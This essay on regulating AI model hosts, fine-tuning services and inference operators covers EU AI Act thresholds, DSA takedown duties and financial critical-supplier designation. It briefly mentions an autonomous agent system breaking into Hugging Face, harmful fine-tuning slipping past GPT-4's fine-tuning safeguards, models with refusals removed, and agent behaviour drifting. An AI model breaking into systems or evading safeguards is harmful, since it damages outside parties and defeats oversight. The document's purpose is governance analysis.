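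Enforcement has been patchy even when a model's purpose is obvious from its filename. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that one Hugging Face user had more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of politicians and commentators. Hugging Face had removed some similar tools after press investigations in 2025, but many others remained. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company also removed a model marketed for cyberattacks, while thousands of models that uploaders had labelled as lacking safety filters remained available.

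Hugging Face also runs "Spaces", small applications that let visitors use a model in the browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the watchdog AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used a language model to read the source code of popular Spaces. Only 3 percent contained a check on the images or video they produced, and none checked what users asked for. The researchers also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which returned only error messages. Of the 1,081 requests these Spaces received in a week, 73 percent were sexual, and 6.7 percent of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

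The audit's 3 percent figure refers to safeguards that the Spaces' creators had written into their own code. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* misreads it as the share of tools on which Hugging Face enforces its policy. Hugging Face may have removed other Spaces entirely. In ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026), the company promises to act on the gaps but disputes that it systematically fails to moderate, and says the researchers' methods produce many false positives. Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), asked the company to explain its reported claim that it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform.

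Most of this evidence concerns sexual images made with fairly small models. Under the middle reading of the AI Act's definition, that harm would hardly count as systemic, since old models can cause it too. The cases still show how a host behaves when violations are easy to recognise. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would be much harder to spot, because its name would look like any other language model's.

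### When the developer is out of reach

Suppose developer A goes out of business a year after releasing its model, and evaluators then discover that the model gives unusually good help with biological weapons. The AI Office can no longer order A to withdraw the model, and A can't enforce its licence, even if the licence forbids such uses. Host C is still distributing the file and can stop within minutes.

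The same problem arises when the uploader is anonymous or lives in a country that won't cooperate. DeepNude's creator took the original program offline after a public outcry, but other people reverse-engineered it and put their versions on GitHub. A regulator would have had to trace each of them, whereas GitHub could disable their projects without knowing who they were. GitHub missed some copies, but it was far better placed to act than the creator, who no longer controlled the program.

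Rules for large developers also do nothing about small models built to cause harm. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 18 experts with differing views on open release, calls such models a known but neglected problem. The people who make them will rarely meet a billion-dollar spending threshold or respond to a regulator, but they usually need somewhere to host the model.

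Defenders of open-source development reply that a repository is not the service that causes the harm. As The Next Web summarises their argument, a law that held Hugging Face responsible for its users' behaviour would also hold GitHub and every cloud provider responsible for theirs, so safeguards belong in the model and in laws against misuse. This is a good argument against punishing a host for whatever a developer's model does, but a weaker one against requiring the host to stop distributing a model after someone has shown it that the model is dangerous. Safeguards inside an open-weight model are also not enough, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

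The argument is even weaker for Spaces, where Hugging Face runs tools on its own machines. In that role it acts partly as an inference operator, and it can stop a tool for everyone who uses it on Spaces.

### EU law on hosting services

The Commission regards the uploader rather than C as the model's provider, but C is a hosting service under another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under Article 16, C must give people an electronic way to report illegal content and must deal with the notices it receives. The DSA also requires C to enforce its own terms proportionately, which gives those terms some legal weight.

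C is not liable for illegal content that it stores for a user unless it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. Gorwa and Veale explain that this knowledge must concern a specific item, and can come from C's own checks or from a notice. The courts ask whether a "diligent economic operator" would have recognised the illegality. C doesn't have to investigate the law or facts behind every upload in detail, so in practice it must remove only what is fairly plainly illegal. Article 8 also prohibits any general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store.

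Weights can be illegal content under the DSA, whose definition covers information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. A model can memorise parts of its training data, and Gorwa and Veale argue that if a simple prompt makes it reproduce an unlawful picture, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of that picture. The law is less clear when a model combines lawful material into something new, such as a song in a living artist's style.

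Some national laws cover tools as well as finished content. In the United Kingdom, the law on indecent images of children extends to data "capable of conversion" into a realistic computer-generated image. Gorwa and Veale think some image generators would meet that test. A law worded this way lets a host treat a model's weights as illegal before anyone has made a picture with them.

A's language model is a harder case, because its ability to help with a pathogen does not obviously make its weights illegal. If A had skipped the risk assessment that Article 55 of the AI Act requires, someone could argue that the upload was illegal "in relation to" that breach, but a court would have to accept the argument. Even then, C might need weeks of scientific work to confirm what the model can do, and Gorwa and Veale doubt that a notice requiring such work would create the knowledge that ends a host's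 protection. The DSA is therefore least useful for the models that people who study catastrophic risks worry about most.

Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reports that EU Commissioner Henna Virkkunen thought existing law, starting with the DSA, was enough to deal with such models. The EU nevertheless adopted a ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that are designed to create intimate images without consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban as targeting the companies that develop these systems and the people who use them to make such images, so it would probably not cover C's ordinary storage of weights.

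Gorwa and Veale note that authorities supervising AI systems also have general product-safety powers to order takedowns and make intermediaries cooperate. Those powers may be of little use against bare model weights, because the AI Act treats models separately from systems.

### Copies and mirrors

The first open-source argument against host duties is that nobody can recall weights once they are public. Bateman and colleagues write that release gives people a permanent ability to use and alter a model. A's weights take up about 800 gigabytes, and someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download them in under two hours. If C removed the file after a week, anyone determined to have it could already have a copy.

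Removal after notice is less effective because downloaded copies can't be recalled, but it still stops new downloads and gives cautious companies a reason to choose another model. A's model is also too large for most people to run. The weights alone would fill ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or about three if compressed to a quarter of their size. Irreversibility strengthens the case for checks before release, when C can still prevent every download from its site. General monitoring helps only if C finds the problem very quickly.

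Copies also turn up on other platforms. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after Civitai announced its ban on models of real people in 2025, users organised an archiving effort and moved many of the models to Hugging Face. When Meta first limited LLaMA to researchers, someone soon put it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central host. Wang and colleagues found that model hubs themselves had mirrored 40.76 percent of the harmful models in their sample, and that 11.99 percent remained accessible after a ban on the original platform. The main site for banned models is CivArchive, which has no published content policy and links to files stored elsewhere.

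The 12 percent is the better measure of evasion, since much of the mirroring may be routine. Neither figure measures how many people still found and used a model after its removal. Mirrors defeat any plan that depends on C alone, whether C checks models before release or removes them afterwards. They matter less if the duty applies to every large host, especially if hosts exchange the digital fingerprints of removed files. CivArchive's links would stop working if the hosts behind them deleted the files. A duty on hosts would not stop people from sharing a model over BitTorrent.

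A well-known developer would probably accept a pre-release check to get the largest audience, but an anonymous uploader with bad intentions would use another site. So these checks work best on the developers who are easiest to reach by other means, and removal after notice matters more for everyone else.

### Three million uploads

Hosts also object that they can't evaluate everything they receive. Hugging Face had about 300,000 model repositories in August 2023 and over 2.9 million models in July 2026, an average increase of roughly 2,400 a day. If one person could test a model thoroughly in a day, the company would need 2,400 evaluators to keep up with new models. Testing properly whether a model could help someone make biological weapons would take longer and require specialists.

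This objection rules out pre-release checks on every upload, and it rules out a general duty to monitor if monitoring means testing what each model can do. Hosts could still check the few models large enough to resemble the most advanced ones. They could also be required to remove models after notice, because someone else would already have identified the problem and reported it.

Hosts cannot rely on keyword searches to decide which models to remove. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that a search of Civitai and Hugging Face for terms associated with abusive sexual images returned over 29,000 models. The terms included "girl" and "realistic", so a host that removed every result would delete a great deal of harmless work. GitHub faced a similar problem in 2021, when it removed code that demonstrated a serious flaw in Microsoft's email software and security researchers protested. Hackers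 were using the flaw, but defenders needed such code to test their systems.

### Small hosts and cautious removals

A host that risks large damages for leaving a model online, and nothing for removing it, will tend to remove it. In 2020 GitHub took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the music industry. It restored the program after taking legal advice, and set up a $1 million fund to help developers fight similar complaints. A company of GitHub's size can afford this. The model host Civitai had fewer than ten reported employees when Gorwa and Veale studied it, and would probably have had to delete a disputed model first and hope nobody complained about the removal.

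Political pressure can work in the same way. In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, citing a licence on some of the underlying software that prohibited political activities. It said the rightsholder had requested the removal, but at first published the request only in redacted form. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*, the company did not remove a comparable model of Joe Biden. Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether officials were involved, but they object to a host enforcing whatever terms an uploader writes.

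Strict liability combined with a general duty to monitor would favour large platforms most, because only they could pay for the staff and the lawsuits. Pre-release checks would have the same effect if they applied to every upload. Removal after notice costs much less, though it needs safeguards against bad notices. Uploaders should be told why their model was removed and be able to appeal, and the host should not be liable for a reasonable decision to keep a model online.

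Exempting small hosts altogether would be a mistake, since harmful models could then collect on the sites that moderate least. A duty could depend on the model rather than the host's size. A tiny host that stores only small image generators would not have to run pre-release checks, however many it stores, but any host that accepted a model like A's would. The DSA, by contrast, reserves its heaviest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a threshold GitHub was well below in 2023.

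### Three possible duties for host C

Before publishing any language model with more than 100 billion parameters, C could require the uploader to prove its identity, declare the training compute and show that it had notified the Commission where necessary. C can read the parameter count from the file. A model with 400 billion parameters passes 10^25 FLOP after about 4.2 trillion tokens of training, a quarter of the number A used, so A would have to show its notification before C published the model.

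A host would not have to repeat the developer's safety tests or decide whether the model was safe enough. It would only confirm that the developer had done what the law already required. This check would take little work, and it would be worth having even if the developer could go to another host.

The 100-billion limit would miss some models, such as one with 70 billion parameters trained on 24 trillion tokens, which also passes 10^25 FLOP. It would also miss many small modifications. C would notice the size if customer B uploaded its whole altered model, but B could instead upload an adapter, a much smaller file that changes the model's behaviour when someone loads the two together. The rule would need to cover adapters for models that had already been through the check. C would also need good security if it stored unreleased weights. An autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging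 Face in 2026, although the company found no sign of tampering with its public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

**Removal after notice.** Suppose a government laboratory finds that an anonymous version of A's model gives reliable help with a pathogen. It would send C the file's address and a summary of the evidence. Gorwa and Veale suggest that hosts create standard "evidence packs" so that people who report a model know what proof to supply. C's staff may be unable to assess a danger this technical, so the law should let C rely on the judgement of an approved scientific body in such cases.

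The notice would also have to be private. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. That may be useful for an argument about bias, but it would draw attention to a model that helps people make weapons.

C would then disable the file and block uploads with the same digital fingerprint. Changing a single parameter would produce a different fingerprint, so C would also look for versions whose uploaders had named the same model as their starting point. If C had required contact details, it could warn everyone who had downloaded the file, which could be as valuable as removing it. If the dangerous model were A's original, C's records might be the only way to find B, and through B to reach inference operator E and its 20 million users. But requiring contact details would prevent researchers from downloading such models anonymously.

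A general monitoring duty would require C to search its whole collection continually for dangerous models. The EU would first have to change Article 8 of the DSA, and C would still have no reliable test to run on millions of files. A duty to look for specific models would be far more practical. C could search for versions of the models on the Commission's systemic-risk list that are labelled as having their refusals removed, and send them to qualified testers. Uploaders could avoid the search by dropping the label, but that would also make their models harder for other users to find.

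## The case for covering fine-tuning services and inference operators

Fine-tuning service D alters a model, and inference operator E produces every answer that its 20 million users read. Both firms are therefore closer to any eventual harm than a host, which passes the model on unchanged. Yet systemic-risk rules in Europe and America usually cover neither firm.

### What a small amount of training can change

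Under the European Commission's one-third rule, customer B would need to use about 13,000 times more computation to count as the provider of its modified model. The rule works well only if modifications as small as B's rarely change a model's risk, and some evidence suggests that they can change it.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) summarises a 2023 study of ways to improve a finished model, including fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets the model use tools. The study measured each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation would have been needed to reach the same benchmark score. Most methods achieved a gain of more than 5, and many achieved more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of what the original training cost.

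With a gain of 5, A's model would perform on those tasks as if A had trained it with 2×10^26 FLOP, which is above both California's threshold and Europe's. If B instead spent a third of A's computation on more of the same training, the total would rise by a factor of only 1.33. The Commission's test can therefore include a modification that improves the model only a little while excluding one that improves it much more.

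These figures are old, and they describe benchmark scores rather than dangerous abilities. Developers have probably built many of the methods into their own training since then, which would leave less for customers to gain. But the law firm DLA Piper says it has seen institutions materially change a model's capabilities with modest data and far less than a third of the computation used to train the original, though it gives no measurements. Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes without the customer intending it.

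*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that recital 111 of the AI Act counts fine-tuning among the activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Training of this last kind, which changes what a model is willing to do but not its abilities, doesn't obviously fit that description.

The Commission's approach seems to leave A responsible for the effects of small modifications. That would be reasonable if A could foresee those effects. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues know of no technique for predicting how far a given amount of fine-tuning could shift a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

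Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, consider an organisation that trains a systemic-risk model on hateful posts and runs the result as a chatbot. If only original developers count as providers, the organisation has no duty to assess the risk, and the developer may not know that the training took place. Hacker and Holweg therefore read the Act as making some fine-tuners providers. The Commission agrees in principle, but its threshold would in practice still exclude this organisation. As Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains, the threshold applies only to downstream firms. If the original developer did the same training, the result would still be its own model, covered by its existing duties.

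### Why the Commission set the threshold high

B's fine-tuning cost about $2,100 at the rent of $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. If that purchase made B the provider of a systemic-risk model, B would take on all the duties in Article 55. A hospital that wanted a model to write its letters would probably drop the plan rather than take on those duties.

A great many firms modify existing models. B. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from just over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. The AI Office could not supervise them all, and most of what they do is harmless or useful. The European Commission defends the threshold on these grounds, saying it lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden.

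A computing threshold is also predictable, because B can calculate its FLOP before it starts, whereas it can only find out how the model behaves afterwards. A mistake would be serious, because a modifier that becomes a provider must comply at once. DLA Piper notes that such a modifier does not get the extension to August 2027 that the Act gives older models.

Evidence of actual harm is also limited. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases "surprisingly scarce" in early 2025, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification, rather than the original model, caused the harm.

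All this is a good reason to spare B the full duties in Article 55, but it does not show that B's modification is insignificant. Under the Act, B has either all the systemic-risk duties or none, so the Commission can avoid overburdening thousands of firms only by treating their changes as insignificant. A lighter set of duties would ease this problem. Williams and colleagues suggest testing for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents as possible examples. They would start with voluntary guidance and with duties on original developers to limit risky modifications, and would regulate modifiers directly only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

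Hacker and Holweg would combine a computing threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured search for risks that the modification creates or increases. Small firms would have simpler paperwork but would still be liable for harm. Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm that substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and they want the directive and the AI Act to use the same test. If courts linked the two laws but kept the one-third threshold, B could escape both a provider's duties and a manufacturer's liability.

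### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing what the two models do. An evaluator would score the original and the modified model on several broad capabilities and add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. Suppose A's model scores 5, 4, 6 and 3 on four capabilities, and B's version scores 5, 4, 8 and 3. The distance between them is:

|5 − 5| + |4 − 4| + |6 − 8| + |3 − 3| = 2

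The regulator would treat B's version as a new model if the distance exceeded a threshold, which Pacchiardi and colleagues leave to policymakers to set. Their second method compares the two models' answers question by question and corrects for the agreement expected by chance between unrelated models. It is better at finding narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on the choice of questions.

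Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first method because breadth defines a general-purpose model. That preference looks doubtful for systemic risk. A version that had become much better at breaking into computers but was otherwise unchanged might be only a short distance from the original, and one with identical abilities but no reluctance to use them would be at a distance of zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities do not. They suggest scoring propensities too, but leave the details to later work.

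Sorting modifications by technique would be quicker. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarises a classification by Hacker and Holweg in which giving a model new instructions or documents to look up is an insubstantial change. Training on human or AI feedback and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) are substantial changes. But the classification does little to settle B's case, because ordinary fine-tuning appears in both groups, depending on whether the adjustments are "minor" or "substantial".

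### Customer B's data on service D's machines

B chose the training examples and knows what it wants the altered model for, but D's machines calculated every change to the weights, so each firm could plausibly claim that the other modified the model.

Fine-tuning services split the work with their customers in different ways. When Thinking Machines launched Tinker in 2025, customers controlled the data and the training method while the company ran the machines. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune its closed GPT-4 model through an API, but it keeps the altered weights.

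Under the AI Act's definition, B is more likely than D to be the provider. The Commission's guidelines also cover models that several firms develop together, and according to the law firm Freshfields, the provider is then typically the group's coordinator, or sometimes the group itself. B looks more like the coordinator than D does, because B sets the aim and pays for the work.

It is less clear who is responsible when a large laboratory fine-tunes its own closed model for a customer. Orrick says that the guidelines treat later development by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. In this case the original provider runs the training, but on the customer's behalf. The sensible reading is that the laboratory remains responsible, since only it holds the original and fine-tuned weights. Williams and colleagues observe that a firm that fine-tunes through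 an API may be less able to find and reduce the resulting risks than one that has the weights.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, take a more flexible approach that would divide responsibility according to what each firm contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Their paper, which Microsoft helped to fund, is mainly about regulated users of AI such as banks, but the same four factors are useful here. B knows the purpose, and D can inspect the work and refuse it. B could therefore be responsible for the truth of what it tells D, and D for checking the work competently.

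An economic argument supports giving D some of the work. Hacker and Holweg defend duties on original developers by appealing to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. One developer can act at the source, whereas a thousand downstream firms would each have to act separately. A fine-tuning service is in a similar position, because one set of checks at D would cover all its customers.

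Hacker and Holweg also recommend keeping the base model, so that evaluators can run the same test on both versions. If only the modified version misbehaves, the modification is the likely cause. D already has both versions. Suppose its test has 10,000 questions and the model uses 2,000 tokens on each. With A's 400 billion parameters, one run takes 1.6×10^19 FLOP, or 1.6 percent of the compute used for B's fine-tuning. D would have to test the original only once.

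An automatic test catches only what its designers thought to look for, and specialists would have to examine the worrying results. Inspecting the training data isn't reliable either. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which researchers got harmful fine-tuning past the defences of GPT-4's fine-tuning service. Skilled customers can fine-tune an open-weight model without a fine-tuning service, so duties on these services would be most effective for closed models, which customers can fine-tune only through the developer or a firm it has authorised.

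### Gaining ability at run time

An operator can make a model more capable without training it, by letting it work longer, giving it tools, having it make many attempts and keeping the best, or dividing a large task among several copies. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count such techniques as changes to the underlying model. For the purposes of the AI Act, then, the operator could be running the same model whether the model spends one second or one week on a task.

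In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) thought that developers were starting to rely on run-time computing because larger training runs were yielding smaller gains. Others disputed that these gains were shrinking, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of o1 shows that longer reasoning can help whether or not they were. According to Caputo, early tests of such reasoning models found larger gains in programming than in open-ended tasks such as writing, probably in part because code gives developers a clear right answer to train on.

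Clear answers also matter when a model is run. Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in a piece of software on 2 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 87 percent for 100 attempts and 98 percent for 200. If each attempt takes 100,000 tokens on A's model, 100 attempts take 8×10^18 FLOP. That would cost about $17 at the assumed rent, or several times more if the chips run less efficiently than in training.

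The formula is too optimistic in practice because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The user must also recognize which attempt succeeded. That is often easy with software but much harder with biology, where a wrong answer may look as convincing as a right one until someone tests it in a laboratory. Run-time computing therefore probably adds more to the risk of cyberattacks than to the risk of biological weapons.

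The operator matters even more when the model is used as an agent. A user gives an agent a goal, and the agent chooses how to pursue it and may enlist other agents to help. Reed and colleagues describe how an agent's behaviour can drift through accumulated interactions. A developer's tests before release may not reveal this drift, but E's records might. Such behaviour can harm outsiders, as it did when a system of agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

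### Two hundred days of ordinary use

The law could cover run-time computing by adding it to the training total. Caputo discusses a version in which cloud firms would monitor how much computation is used to run each model. They would tell the regulator when that amount passed a threshold set above the model's training computation, unless the regulator had authorised the use or trusted the customer.

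The difficulty is that ordinary use adds up very quickly. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, known as the active parameters. A model with 10^11 active parameters needs about 2×10^11 FLOP per token. If an operator serves a trillion tokens a day, the total after 200 days is:

2×10^11 × 10^12 × 200 = 4×10^25 FLOP

That is as much computation as A used for its training. The operator might have spent those 200 days on a harmless task such as correcting people's spelling. A small model trained with only 10^24 FLOP would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 45 days of such use, without becoming more capable. A rule on total computation would mostly identify popular models, so legislators would need to count the computation used to run a model separately from the computation used to train it.

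Ordinary service and training can overlap. The Commission counts computation that generates private synthetic training data as part of training. If an operator stores its answers and later trains a model on them, the computation that produced those answers arguably counts as training after the fact. The operator would need to record which answers it reused.

Each customer's usage would be more informative. Suppose a single account on E's service runs 1,000 agents day and night, each producing 50 tokens a second. Together they produce 4.3 billion tokens a day, about as much as 2.2 million of E's ordinary users do. E could see this in its billing records without reading any prompts or outputs. A large account may well belong to a software company with a lot of code to write, so high usage would only be a reason to ask questions. Looking for high usage would also miss the $17 search for software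 flaws, which supports Caputo's warning that dangerous uses may not need extraordinary amounts of computing.

### Possible triggers for operators

| Trigger | What it measures well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens served | How much an operator's models do | Counts a spam filter's tokens like those of an advanced agent |
| Users | How many people a failure could affect | Counts a company with 1,000 agents as one user |
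| Agents at work | Capacity for long, independent tasks | Has no agreed unit, since one agent can start others |
| Chips under control | Capacity to run large models at scale | Does not reveal what the chips are doing |

E serves 40 billion tokens a day to its 20 million users. At the efficiency assumed for training, it would need about 930 chips, and probably more in practice. The chip count is the easiest of these figures for an outsider to verify, because the compute provider has it too. The number of agents is the hardest, because E receives requests from a customer's software and may be unable to tell whether ten requests come from ten agents or from one.

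None of the four triggers measures how dangerous the model is. A small operator with an advanced model could pose a considerable risk of catastrophe, more than one that serves a trillion tokens from a weak model. For rules against misuse, it makes more sense to start with the model, for example by covering anyone who offers the public a model on the Commission's systemic-risk list or a modified version of one. The number of tokens or chips could then determine how elaborate the operator's precautions must be. The number of users is more relevant to society's dependence on a service, which finance and platform law address through designation.

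A trigger based on what customers do with the model would be difficult for E to apply. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to discern, and that a system can move into a stricter risk class when someone uses it for a new purpose. E's customers may make such a change without telling E.

### Monitoring, incident reports and suspensions

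A duty to monitor could start by requiring E to check who its largest customers are and look into sudden changes in their use. A stricter duty would require E to screen requests and answers automatically for a short list of dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. Large developers already look for misuse on their own services, so the methods exist, but E would have to adapt them to B's version of the model.

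Incident reports would give A some of the information about how the model is used that Article 55 does not oblige E to share. If E had to report serious incidents to both the AI Office and A, then A could warn other operators and test whether its original model has the same fault. The law would have to specify what counts as serious, because otherwise E might report every complaint or none.

A law could also require E to suspend an account when there is strong evidence of an attack in progress. But E's customer may be a business with thousands of innocent users, so in less urgent cases E could first ask that business to remove the user responsible. A customer whose account E suspended by mistake would need a quick appeal.

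The AI Office might also need the power to order E to restrict or replace a model. Its authority over model providers does not include this power. Such an order would protect all 20 million users at once but would also interrupt their service, so E would need time to find a substitute unless the danger was immediate.

### A developer's own service and E's

Suppose A offered the same chatbot as E. A would know how it trained the model and what its tests found, and it could retrain the model if users discovered a fault. Article 55 would already require A to assess the risks of using the model this way. E has none of these systemic-risk duties, even though its competing service has just as many users and the same risks.

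Giving E all of A's duties would be a poor solution, because E cannot describe training it did not carry out. The Act requires A to give documentation to firms that build systems on its model. The Commission's list of contents for that documentation includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policies, technical specifications and information about training data, but not the results of tests for dangerous abilities. If the law made E watch for those abilities, it should also make A share the relevant results, confidentially where necessary.

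E would have to do some testing of its own, because a developer's trials may not predict how a system behaves elsewhere. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine in the company's offices. The first version lost money. Better models and a second agent acting as chief executive improved the results considerably. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses were trivial, but they show how much a system's performance can depend on its setting and users.

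Under Hacker and Holweg's reading of the Act, some operators would already be model providers. They argue that a firm which puts its own name on a general-purpose model should take on a provider's duties, as a firm that rebrands a high-risk system does. E would be a provider if it called its chatbot "E-GPT". This reading goes beyond the Act's definition of a provider, since E did not develop the model. Hacker and Holweg also say that a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT" should be enough to avoid these duties, although changing the name would not reduce the risk.

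### Privacy, thin margins and self-hosting

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems. A duty to monitor could turn E into an informant, and Caputo warns that governments able to watch and control the use of AI in detail could abuse people's rights. Checking the totals for each account avoids most of this problem. Automatic screening is more intrusive, but E could limit it to a few dangers, delete the results quickly and let staff read only flagged conversations. The rules could require a court order before E passes a user's identity to the authorities.

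Some privacy would still be lost. An operator that has promised a hospital or a law firm to keep no records cannot notice a pattern of misuse that develops over weeks. Legislators could exempt customers whose identity and purpose the operator has verified, or accept that services that keep no records will miss such patterns.

Cost is a serious concern because operators of open-weight models often sell access to the same models and so compete largely on price. The computing need not cost much. If a checking model with 4 billion parameters read every token that A's model processed, it would add about 1 percent to E's computation. Staff could cost more. If E's users had 20 million conversations a day and the software flagged one in 100,000, staff would have 200 to read, which at ten minutes each would take four or five people working full-time. E could afford this, but an operator with a few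 thousand customers might struggle to pay for even a small monitoring program. Exempting small operators completely would give malicious users an obvious place to go, so a regulator might instead supply them with a free checking model and a shared team of reviewers.

Anyone with the weights can avoid operators by running the model privately. The ten chips that A's model needs would cost $720 a day to rent. No duty on E would stop a competent attacker with that much money. This objection is weak for closed models, unless someone steals the weights.

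Self-hosting also becomes harder as the task grows. Running 1,000 agents on A's model would take at least 100 chips, or $7,200 a day, and the skill to keep them working. The compute provider would have the customer's name and bill, but only the customer would see what the agents were doing.

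## How finance and platform law designate services others depend on

A financial supervisor would judge inference operator E mainly by how many other organisations would be in trouble if it stopped working. On this view, an authority should designate a supplier if its failure would cause many others to fail, whatever the supplier sells.

A bank can inspect its own supplier, but it does not know how many competitors rely on the same one, and it has little reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect them. The Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) argues that some suppliers become so critical that no single customer can adequately monitor or manage the risk they pose.

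Even a careful customer can underestimate its risk of losing a service. Suppose a bank runs its customer service on E's chatbot and keeps a rival operator as a backup. Each is down 0.1 percent of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for about half a minute a year. But if both rent their chips from compute provider F, and F fails 0.05 percent of the time, the bank has no chatbot for more than four hours a year.

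The Bank of England accepts that concentration is not always harmful. F may be more reliable than any servers the banks could run themselves. But if F failed, the banks would all fail at once instead of one by one.

### Nineteen firms under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Most of it sets rules for how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage their own technology, but it also gives EU authorities direct oversight of "critical" outside suppliers of information and communications technology (ICT). RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that this technology includes cloud computing, software, data analytics and networks.

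The three EU authorities for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets jointly decide which technology suppliers are critical to the financial sector. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), from ESMA, the securities authority, describes how they drew up the first list. They first collected the registers of technology contracts that financial firms have to keep. They then worked with national supervisors to assess how critical each supplier was. They notified the suppliers they considered critical and read their written replies before deciding.

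Article 31 of DORA sets four criteria for deciding whether a supplier is critical. The authorities consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given the number of its customers and the assets they hold. They also consider whether those customers are systemically important, whether they use the supplier for critical or important functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. Reliance through a subcontractor counts too. If 200 banks used company E's chatbot for important functions and E rented all its machines from company F, the authorities could find F critical even though no bank had a contract with it.

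The list of 18 November 2025 names 19 firms. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) sorts them into very large cloud providers, data-centre providers, infrastructure and network providers, and suppliers of technology made for finance. The firms include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group and the telecoms company Orange, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. Because these companies sell such different things, a rule based on any one technology would have missed some of them.

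One of the three authorities becomes each supplier's Lead Overseer. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes, for example to security or subcontracting. The supplier has 60 days to say it will follow a recommendation or explain why it will not. The overseer cannot fine a supplier for refusing, but as a last resort national supervisors can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service.

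DORA allows penalties only to make suppliers cooperate with the overseer's inquiries and report on what they have done. The maximum is 1 percent of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of non-compliance, for up to six months. That adds up to about half a percent of a year's turnover, compared with the AI Act's maximum of 3 percent for model providers.

### The British regime for critical third parties

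In the United Kingdom, the finance ministry, HM Treasury, can designate a supplier to financial firms as a "critical third party" under section 312L of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. It may do so only if it thinks that failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of financial firms that use them. Activities count as essential under the act if the whole UK economy needs them, not just the financial system.

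The Treasury usually acts on the advice of the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in financial markets. These regulators first examine how many firms use the supplier and how important those firms are, then how a disruption could spread and how quickly. They also consider whether customers could switch suppliers in time and whether the supplier has direct access to customers' data or other assets. They do not normally recommend designating a supplier if another authority already supervises the resilience of the same service.

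HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) allows about six months for each case, half of which is for the supplier to make its arguments. Parliament does not debate or approve the designation. A supplier can be designated without having done anything wrong. Minister Rachel Blake told Parliament in a letter that designation implies no judgement on a service's quality, security or reliability (summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime*, 2026).

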